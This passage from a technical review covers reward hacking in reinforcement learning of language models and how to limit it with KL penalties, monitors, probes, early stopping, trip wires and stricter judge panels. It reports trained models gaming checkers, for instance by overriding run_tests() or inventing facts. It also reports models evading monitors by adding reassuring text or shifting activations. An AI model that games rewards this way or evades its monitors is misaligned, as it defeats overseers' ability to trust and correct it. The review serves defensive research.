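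*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) explains why training tends to favor the easier reward. In the simplest case, no answer earns both rewards. A short guess always earns the point for brevity, while a serious attempt earns the point for correctness only with probability ρ. With equal weights of 0.5, the guess has an expected reward of 0.5 and the attempt has 0.5ρ, so the guess scores higher on average whenever ρ is below 1. For a simplified model with three possible actions, the paper proves that the expected GRPO updates lead to the easier reward from any starting point, even when some answers can earn both.

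Giving the rule a smaller weight does not always prevent collapse. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the rule, the serious attempt has the higher expected reward as long as ρ is above 11%. But on harder prompts, a group may contain no correct answers, so its rewards are only 0 and 0.1. GRPO's scaling then gives the short guesses the same advantage as if they had earned the full point. In one setting, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 down to 0.1 for the easy reward, and the smaller of two models eventually collapsed with every one.

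The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B when the scoring rule awards a point for answers under 200 tokens. "Solved" is the share of new maths problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Solved (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 |
| Average of both | 22.0 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3 | 9 |
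| Both required | 21.9 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1 | 175 |

Multiplying the two pass-or-fail scores, which requires an answer to meet both conditions, failed as badly as adding them. The product no longer rewarded wrong answers, but it also gave no reward for correct derivations of 200 tokens or more. A nine-token guess always meets the length limit and is sometimes right, so guessing was probably the easiest way to get any reward.

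The last row uses the formula from the last column of the previous table, with correctness in place of quality. A correct short answer gets 1, a correct long one gets 0.5, and a wrong answer gets 0. The model trained this way scored about five points lower than one trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with programs. When they added a point for running fast, the model trained on the average wrote fast programs that were often wrong, while the model trained on the conditional score kept its accuracy.

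For a conditional reward, the designer must decide which score comes first. Li and colleagues suggest training a copy of the model on each score alone for 300 steps and giving priority to the score that moves the model least from its starting point. In their tests, the easy rewards moved it between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. A score that moves the model far within 300 steps probably has an easy exploit, so the test also serves as a warning. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove the score that moves the model less is sound. If the score that comes first is itself a constraint check, a one-word answer like "config" still passes.

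Yuan and colleagues kept the sum but adjusted its weights during training, raising the weight of any score that was low, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 55.9% before training to 60.7%, whereas with fixed equal weights it fell to 37.5%. The average format score was lower, at 70.2 compared with 94.4 for fixed weights. That is a good trade if accuracy matters most, but the method doesn't take the importance of each score into account, and it would shift weight towards format if format were lagging.

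### Penalties for known exploits

A designer who has seen an exploit can also subtract points for it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions, where the model had to reason between two tags before giving its answer. They penalised two exploits. In one, the model simply states the answer between the tags, without any reasoning. In the other, it writes its reasoning before the opening tag. The reward is

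1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer penalty uses a small neural network to measure how similar the reasoning is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when too many words come before the opening tag.

| Model and test | Hacking rate without penalties | With penalties | Accuracy without penalties | With penalties |
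|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same kind of questions | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same kind of questions | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other health questions | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The penalties worked well for Qwen but helped Llama only slightly. On unfamiliar questions, the Llama model with penalties did worse on both measures. The untrained Llama had a hacking rate of only 0.03 on the first test, so there was little hacking to reduce.

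These figures come from 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions per dataset. The larger problem is that Bin Tarek and Beheshti measured hacking with the same two heuristics they used as penalties, so a model that learned to leak the answer in words unlike the listed phrases would no longer count as hacking. They also asked 15 people to compare responses from the trained Llama and the untrained model. The people clearly preferred the trained Llama, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

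The formula also adds its terms together, so credit for correctness can outweigh a penalty. It doesn't specify a correctness score for a right answer in the wrong format. If such an answer gets the full point, a leak with a similarity of 0.8 still earns 0.6, while careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer earns 0. A safer version would give credit for correctness only when neither penalty applies, though an honest answer penalized by mistake would then lose its whole reward.

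### Dividing the work between code and a model

Penalties can only cover exploits that someone has already described. A language model acting as judge can read the whole text and might object to an exploit that nobody has listed. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of check to test whether a response follows instructions, using code for length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, for style and content. Each part gives 0 or 1, and the reward is the average.

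They first tested this division on pairs of responses, where the checker had to pick the one that followed the instructions better.

| Checker | Accuracy on length, format and keywords (%) | Accuracy on style and content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 |

The model did particularly badly on keywords and length, which code can count exactly. In training, combining code checks with the judge raised the IFEval score of an early Tülu 3 model from 68.4 to 84.5. The score was 74.7 without the judge and 81.7 when the judge checked everything. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a large fall on that benchmark after training on code checks alone. The two groups started from different versions of Tülu 3, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. The win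 rate of a second model that Peng and colleagues trained fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

The judge took about 180 seconds to score a batch on eight high-end processors, which was 80% of the time for each training step. A smaller judge, trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts, took 120 seconds on one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

Replacing all the rules with a judge would solve the negation problem, since any current language model can interpret "It was not in any way very good" correctly, but it would introduce weaknesses that rules don't have. Peng and colleagues mention bias and adversarial attacks, and they saw the reward climb faster when the judge did all the checking, possibly because it was easier to hack. In earlier experiments, for example, a trained maths checker accepted a lone "{" and a judge accepted nested code in place of an answer. A fixed rule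 would reject both with very little computation. A judge's exploits are also harder to find in advance, because there is no code to read.

Code should check whatever it can check exactly, and a judge is worth using where meaning matters. The two scores shouldn't simply be averaged, because an answer that passes every code check and fails on style and content would still earn 0.5, as it does in VERIF.

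Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, instead multiply the rule-based score by a second score from a network that learns to tell human answers from the model's. The network keeps learning during training, so if an exploit becomes common, it can learn to recognise it, and the exploit's reward shrinks. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little hacking, while a model trained on the checker alone ended up using the exploit. The method needs human answers, 22,000 for the study's bug-fixing task. It also favours answers that look human, which isn't always the intended quality.

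### Hiding or varying the rules

Keeping a rule secret takes no effort, and it makes the rule harder to game for anyone who would otherwise read it. Companies began to avoid the words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list only after its publication, and an agent can't copy expected outputs from a test file that it can't open. Constraints that the prompt has to state can't be kept secret.

A policy in training can learn to exploit a rule it has never seen, because each reward carries some information about the rule. Suppose a scorer secretly gives a bonus for one word out of 1,000. Someone who can submit texts and see exact scores could find the word with ten texts, by testing half the remaining words each time and keeping whichever half contains it. Reinforcement learning is less systematic, but it gets far more feedback. If one answer in 1,000 contains the word by chance, about 5,300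 answers in a run of 5.3 million will earn the bonus. Secrecy can therefore delay an exploit that the model would hardly ever produce by accident, but it offers little protection against one that turns up in ordinary samples.

Varying the rules is more promising because the same trick then doesn't always raise the score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a text, by randomly leaving out some criteria during training. The paper presents this as less work than writing extra criteria against known failures, and the method needs no additional judge.

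Omitting criteria at random weakens an exploit but may not reverse its advantage. Suppose a scorer rewards answers for being correct, short and negative. A short negative guess meets two of these criteria, while a long, positive, correct answer meets one. If the scorer picks a single criterion at random, the guess still wins two times out of three. Li and colleagues tried *Rubric Dropout* with these three rewards, and the model exploited both of the easy ones while its correctness fell sharply.

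The versions of a rule therefore need different gaps. Alternating between a three-word and a five-word negation window doesn't stop "great great great", which scores the same with both. Renaming the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles is a better variation, because it makes any list of names useless. Egashira and colleagues' trigger, which worked only half the time, suggests that variation may work even if an exploit still succeeds some of the time.

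With GRPO, all answers in a group should be scored with the same version of the rules. Otherwise an answer can score higher than an identical one because it was randomly assigned an easier version, and the policy learns from that random difference.

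## Limiting the optimisation

Some scorers remain exploitable after every repair, because nobody can compute what the rules leave out. A designer who has to train on such a scorer can limit how far the policy moves, how long it trains or which outputs it learns from. Each limit can also hold back real improvement, so it is worth using only where it holds back the exploit more.

### Setting a KL penalty

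Designers commonly either keep β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, fixed for the whole run or choose a target KL divergence and have the program adjust β to stay near it. In both cases, the earlier comparison of Δ/β with ln(h/e) gives a starting value, and people can then rate outputs from a few short runs with different settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that in experiments with learned reward models, true quality started to fall once the divergence grew too large.

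Some researchers set β far too low to stop an exploit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a β of 0.001. The reward was 3.0 for passing the tests plus 0.5 for code that compiled, and a loophole let wrong programs pass. All ten runs without further protection learned to use the loophole. The exploit scores 3 points more than an honest program that fails, so Δ/β is 3,000. If the exploit made up one answer in 1,000 at the start, β would have to be above 3/ln(1,000), or about 0.43, to keep it less common than honest failures.

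A strong penalty can limit the intended improvement. When Yoon and colleagues made theirs strong enough to restore the quality of the answers, constraint satisfaction ended up less than one point above its starting value. Caution at an earlier stage of training may even make reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data at three levels of conservatism, then continued training against learned reward models. The more conservative the first stage, the more damage reward hacking did in the second. This doesn't count against a KL penalty during reinforcement learning itself, but it is a reason not to assume that a cautiously trained starting model is safer.

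A KL penalty depends only on how likely the starting model was to write a text, so it can penalise an exploit less than a real improvement. Making a model always use an exploit that occurs once in a thousand outputs produces a KL divergence of about 6.9, the same as making GPT-2 always include "amazing". If a model learns to write a better explanation of 500 tokens and diverges from the starting model by an average of 0.02 per token, the total is 10. The penalty is therefore weakest against exploits that resemble ordinary text, such as "Nobody would call this good".

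### Extreme scores

A KL penalty can also fail if a few outputs have enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the scorer's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. They prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

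Suppose a faulty rule gives some outputs scores of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and the starting model writes the output with score t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises the probability of one of these outputs to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| Score of the exploit | Starting probability | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 10 | 0.60 |
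| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | about 10 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | about 10 | 0.0013 |

The gain is the same in every row, while the penalty shrinks towards zero. In the last row, 9,999 answers in 10,000 are unchanged, so the true quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true quality, and the quality has no upper limit, a weaker penalty can instead raise the quality indefinitely. Scores from the two learned reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence than to settle on one of these low-KL policies.

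The argument doesn't apply to a score between 0 and 1, because a policy that uses an exploit in 1% of its answers can raise its average score by at most 0.01. That covers pass-or-fail checkers and VADER's final score, which never exceeds 1. The argument might apply to VADER's raw sum. A repeated word becomes easier to predict, so the probability of a long run of "great" may fall more slowly than exponentially with its length. A length limit caps the sum, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a distribution can behave like a heavy-tailed one well before it reaches its limit.

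The remedy is to limit each output's score to a fixed range. Limiting only the average score doesn't help. GRPO already gives some protection, because a single outlier in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9 whether it scores 100 or 100,000. Ordinary reward hacking is still possible with a bounded score, as the example of "great" repeated ten times showed.

### Early stopping

Training against a flawed score often improves the true quality before damaging it, so a designer can try to stop before the damage begins. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry. A policy's action frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. The average score and the true reward increase fastest in different directions through this solid.

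If the angle between the score's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, moving in the score's direction raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a wall of the solid, for instance because the frequency of some action can't fall below zero. Training then continues along the wall in whatever direction still raises the score, which can lower the true reward.

Suppose the designer knows that the two directions are at most 30° apart, and the wall turns training 70° away from the score's direction. The true direction could then be up to 100° from the path, in which case the true reward would fall by 0.17 per unit of movement. It could also be only 40° from the path, and the true reward would rise by 0.77. The rule guards against the worst case, so it stops here. With θ as the largest possible angle, it stops when

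gain in score / distance moved < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain per unit of distance

In the example, the gain has dropped to cos 70°, or 0.34 of the steepest gain, which is below sin 30° = 0.5. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, stopping early gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule needs a value for θ, which the designer can estimate only with some way of judging the true reward, such as expert ratings. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds. For a language model, the designer would have to estimate the action frequencies from samples, which would take a lot of computation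 and give noisy results.

A designer who can judge the true reward on a small sample can use those judgements to decide when to stop training. In practice, the designer keeps one measure out of training, applies it to saved versions of the model, and stops when the score falls. The measure could be human ratings, a stricter set of tests, or the renaming test for the train puzzles. The benefit can be large, since Fu and colleagues' run without reward shaping produced a good version of the model before collapsing.

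One reasonable schedule is to test 200 fixed prompts every 25 steps. With a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. The designer could stop after two drops in a row or one large one, return to the best earlier version and test it on new prompts, because picking the best of many versions favours those that scored well by chance. Early stopping loses anything the model would have learned later, and it doesn't help if the model learns the exploit before making any real improvement.

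### Penalising or screening out detected exploits

Wong and colleagues compared limits that act on individual answers. They built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack without any instruction to do so:

- In the programming task, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. A program that defines its own run_tests() replaces the real tests.
- In the medical task, patients add a leading question, which suggests a wrong diagnosis half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient.
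- In the biography task, the reward combines detail, factual correctness and general quality, with double weight on detail. The model learned to invent facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, and its correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

Most of the experiments used the programming task, the only one with a rule-based checker. During training, a monitor flagged suspicious answers. Flagged answers either lost points (the penalty), normally as many as a correct solution earned, or were removed so that the model learned nothing from them (screening). The two monitors were a language model judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems, among other things.

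Penalties based on either monitor failed in most runs. With the judge-based penalty, the model solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. With the probe-based penalty, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

The main problem was that the policy could exploit the monitors' errors, not that the monitors were inaccurate. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy can't exploit random errors.

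The expected rewards help explain the results. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor and a penalty of 3.0, an exploit earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 on average. If the model solves 35% of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. At the starting success rate of 20%, an honest attempt earns only 0.8, the same as the exploit, and on a problem that the model can't solve it earns 0.2. The exploit would earn less than an honest failure only if the penalty were above 3.75.

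A higher success rate should therefore reduce hacking, and it did. When the researchers replaced hard problems with easier ones, so that the model's initial success rate was 49%, the model hacked in only 60% of the unmonitored runs, compared with 100% on the hard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average.

Penalties at half the usual strength didn't prevent hacking. Stronger penalties prevented more of it but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty had double strength and grew with the monitor's score, the policy degenerated into giving almost entirely wrong answers in 40% of the runs.

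Screening gives the policy less information about the monitor. With the probe, it stopped the policy from changing its activations to avoid detection, though some runs still hacked with answers that the probe had misjudged from the start. With the judge, screening did not help. In earlier experiments on the same loophole, with three runs per setting, penalties prevented more hacking than screening but reduced honest performance by about two points more. Screening can fail when the monitor removes most of the answers, because the few exploits that get through then dominate those that remain. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and a co-author, 2026) proposes another variant, which lowers the advantage of answers that look like shortcuts.

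### Inoculation prompting and differences between runs

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version of the comparison, covered the programming and medical tasks and included inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction during training that invites the exploit, such as asking the model to care only about passing the tests. The designer then removes the instruction, hoping that the model associates the exploit with it and will behave normally without it.

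On the programming task, inoculation prompting gave only modest protection. After the researchers removed the instruction, some models rarely hacked and others almost always did. The wording that protected best described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced honest performance the most. Such an instruction is hard to write for an exploit that nobody has found.

Results also varied widely between seeds with the other methods. Most of the early runs either showed no hacking or reached a rate of 40% to 60%, so an average over three runs is not very informative. If half of all runs hacked, three runs would all be clean 12.5% of the time. Even ten clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

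### How models got past the monitors

With the judge as monitor, exploits increasingly came with reassuring text. Wong and colleagues found that 29% of exploits in these runs had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and 21% had printed test cases with labels, again compared with 5%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so they probably explain a small part of its failure.

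The accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% on answers from three of these runs. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, so a second language model is not an independent check.

A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of how much accuracy it would lose during training. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed sample, but the more capable ones tended to lose less. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

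The policy first used answers that the probe already misjudged, and only later changed its activations. A probe trained on exploits from three earlier runs worked much better. In repeats of those three runs with this probe, hacking didn't emerge and the activations didn't shift. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with new seeds, although the policy still learned to change its activations in those runs.

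Wong and colleagues then combined the most promising changes: a more sensitive monitor, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. In the medical task, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and honest performance fell by at most 1.2 points. In the biography task, the improved judge suppressed the hacking, but correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 without the loophole. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. These monitors also benefited from examples of the exploits, which a designer facing an unknown exploit wouldn't have.

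### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker's errors are random and the designer knows how often they occur, the training algorithm can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the checker's reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are again the false positive and false negative rates. With the earlier rates of 10% and 20%, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so they average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. Wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These are the rewards that a perfect checker would give.

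Applying the correction before GRPO's usual scaling has no effect, because the scaling cancels any constant added to all rewards or used to multiply them. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages. They also propose a version that needs only ρ⁻. It weights accepted answers by ρ⁻ and rejected ones by ρ⁻ − 1, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. To estimate ρ⁻ during training, they send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model and count how many it accepts.

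When the errors came from a real rule-based maths checker, this second version raised average scores on four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Part of the gain may come from dropping GRPO's scaling, because random errors with constant rates weaken the average update without changing its direction.

The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for all answers, but an exploit violates this assumption. If the checker always accepts "config", the corrected reward for "config" is 1.29, more than it got before the correction. As the policy uses the exploit more often, the false positive rate rises. When it reaches 80%, with 20% false negatives, the formula's denominator is zero.

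Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on the answer's format, and both corrections still helped. But false positives remained equally common in all formats, and a hash of the answer's text determined which answers the checker misjudged. The policy therefore had no general trick to learn, so the result doesn't show that the corrections are safe against exploits.

### Choosing a limit

| Fault | Suitable limit | Cost in honest performance |
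|---|---|---|
| A rare exploit that scores only slightly higher than honest work | KL penalty | Slows real improvement as well |
| A score with no upper limit | A bound on each output's score, plus a KL penalty | Differences between good and very good outputs shrink |
| An exploit that appears only after real improvement | Early stopping on a held-out measure | Any later improvement; 10% to 44% of the true reward with the worst-case rule |
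| A known exploit that a robust monitor can recognise | Penalty | Wrong flags punish honest answers |
| A known exploit that a probe can recognise | Screening | Fewer answers to learn from; about two points less costly than penalties in small tests |
| An exploit that pays off mainly on hard prompts | Easier prompts | Less practice on hard ones, though the programming task showed no loss |
| Random errors at known rates | Correction, or no change if the rates are low | Little, but estimating the rates takes labels or a second model |
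| A common exploit that resembles ordinary text and that no monitor reliably recognises | None of these; repair the rule or stop using the score as a target | Whatever real improvement the score would have brought |

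## Detecting exploitation and judging a model that has learned it

The clearest sign of reward hacking during training is a score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge's score kept rising until almost the end of the run. On HealthBench, a separate test with grading criteria written by physicians, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

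Moya and colleagues proved that rewards alone can't distinguish hacks from correct answers, so the designer needs an independent measure. This can be the measure kept out of training for early stopping, or a quality score like the one Yoon and colleagues used. The designer should apply the training score and the independent measure to the same outputs, written for a fixed set of prompts not used in training. If the score comes from training prompts and the independent measure from new ones, a gap between them may mean only that the model has memorised some of its training data.

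### What to log

Independent ratings take time, so it helps to have quick signals that show where to look. The most specific is how often each rule fires. If VADER is the reward, a designer can log how many points per review come from negation, "but", capitals and repeated words. If negation's share of the positive points rises from 2% at the start to 30% at step 200, the reviews in which it fired are the ones to read. For a programmatic checker, the equivalent is the pass rate for each type of constraint or each test, with crashes and timeouts counted separately.

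Output length can rise or fall, as it did in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, but a change in length isn't enough to show exploitation. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with a much better one.

Repetition is worth measuring both within outputs and across them. The share of three-word sequences that occur more than once in a text would reveal an output that repeats "great" over and over. It would not reveal a model that answers thousands of prompts with the same polished sentence, so the designer should also count how many outputs share their first few words.

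Finally, people should keep reading high-scoring and random outputs at regular intervals, as they did in the search for exploits before training.

### How many outputs to read

If a share p of all outputs contain an exploit, the chance of seeing at least one in n random outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a 95% chance requires 299 outputs. The last column assumes that readers recognise only half of the exploits they see.

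| Share of outputs with the exploit | Outputs to read for a 95% chance | If readers miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Reading only the highest-scoring outputs can reduce the number needed to find an exploit. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit and all of them are in the top tenth by score, 10% of that tenth contain it, and reading 29 of those outputs at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But this sample can't be used to estimate how common the exploit is overall, and the method doesn't help if the exploit scores no higher than honest work.

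Readers need fewer outputs to notice an exploit than to measure whether it is spreading. Suppose they find the exploit in 3 of 300 outputs at one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and in 9 of 300 at the next. If the true rate hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven. Once readers can describe an exploit exactly, it makes more sense to write a short program that counts it in every logged output than to keep reading samples.

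### Trip wires

Some exploits appear mainly on certain prompts, and a random sample may include few of them. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote prompts, called trip wires, that invite known exploits. In one, the model must write a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A checker that only looks for paired brackets accepts the literal answer "<<title>>", which contains no actual title. The model triggers the trip wire if it gives that answer.

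Guo and colleagues looked for four patterns, which they had observed in models trained on constraint checks:

- copying a placeholder such as "<<title>>" or "[name]" instead of filling it in
- writing a list with dummy entries
- reaching a required count by trivial repetition, such as "p p p"
- copying section markers without writing the sections

Let T be the set of trip wires, R(I) the model's response to trip wire I, and D(I) the patterns listed for that prompt. The hack rate is

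(1/|T|) × Σ 1[R(I) matches at least one pattern in D(I)]

where the sum runs over all trip wires in T, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 200 trip wires and 30 matching responses, the rate is 15%. A response that matches three patterns counts once.

The same project included IntentCheck, a language model that reads the request without its constraints and decides whether the response fulfils it. A response earned a reward only if it passed IntentCheck and every other check. Guo and colleagues report that this lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. They don't give the number of trip wires. If there were 200, the drop would be only slightly larger than chance could plausibly explain, but if there were 1,000, it would be clear.

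Other comparisons in the study suggest that the effect is real. When the reward came from code checks alone, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. One model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval while hacking at a high rate, so its benchmark score didn't reveal the problem. Asked whether a review of a permanently closed restaurant was negative or positive, a model trained this way answered "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". A small KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking. IntentCheck still worked well when a 7-billion-parameter judge replaced the usual 32-billion-parameter one.

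Guo and colleagues kept the trip wires out of the reward because a policy can learn to get around any measure it is trained on. If the reward penalised copying "<<title>>", the model might write "<<a title>>" instead, which is just as empty but matches no pattern. The monitor-based penalties Wong and colleagues tested often failed in a similar way. Picking the training run with the lowest hack rate from many also optimises mildly against the trip wires, so a careful designer would keep a second set for the final decision.

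Trip wires find only the patterns on the list. "Config" copies no placeholder, isn't a list and repeats nothing, so it would pass all four tests. When readers discover a new exploit, the designer can write a trip wire for it and run it on the saved checkpoints to find when the exploit began.

A trip wire can also catch exploits that nobody has listed if no honest answer to the prompt would score high. For the restaurant reviews, the prompt could ask for a review of a meal with cold soup and a rude waiter. A strongly positive VADER score then means that the model either ignored the request or found a way to make criticism score as praise. For code, a test that contradicts the written task works the same way, since only a program that violates the task can pass.

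### Comparing a judge with a stricter panel

A designer can also measure how many of the newly earned points are undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for rubrics, where a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained models with two judges, the weaker GPT-4o-mini and the better GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

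At every 25th step, the researchers selected the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge starts to credit 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%. Counting only new credits separates what the model is learning from errors that were there from the start.

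| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trend is more informative than the level. A judge that is inconsistent on a borderline criterion may credit it at one checkpoint but not at the one before, even if the two answers are equally good, and such credits are more likely to be wrong. But the panel had to be unanimous, so some undeserved credits aren't counted. Repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced the same rise of about 25 points.

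The types of error hardly changed during training. Judges gave undeserved credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without the required detail. Each type's share of the 53,447 undeserved credits was similar early and late in training and for both judges, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other judge. A designer who read the errors from the first few checkpoints would therefore have seen most of the kinds that came later.

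### A diagnostic from the model's own probabilities

The panel needs three expensive judgements per answer, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric into the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. The same model then computed the average log-likelihood per token of those answers twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without. The diagnostic is

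gap = log-likelihood without the rubric − log-likelihood with the rubric

An answer might average −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, for a gap of −0.4. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the model answers as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both stopped improving in the middle of training, while the training judge's score gave no reason to stop.

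This makes the gap a promising stopping signal, although stopping at a worse point lowered the panel score only slightly. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping by the training judge's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The decline on HealthBench was more serious. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### Better judging doesn't add missing criteria

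In the comparison with the panel, the run with the better judge on medical questions showed no apparent problem. The panel's three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics partly explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were correct or on the absence of something undesirable. A long answer with many factual claims scores well under such a rubric, even if several of the claims are wrong.

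The comparison without the rubric is also biased, because the judges were instructed to score a long answer with several errors lower than a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that the training had encouraged. The evidence is also correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and all the judges are language models. In a separate check, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

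The weak judge misapplied its criteria, which is like having a faulty rule, and the rubric was also incomplete. A more accurate judge reduced the first problem but couldn't remove the second, because the rubric didn't cover padding. The same limit applies to fixed rules. A corrected copy of VADER would expose a model that had learned to write "not remotely so good", but it would give "great great great" the same high score as the original does. The independent measure therefore has to test the intended quality, not just apply the same rules more accurately.

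### Finding the onset of a planted exploit

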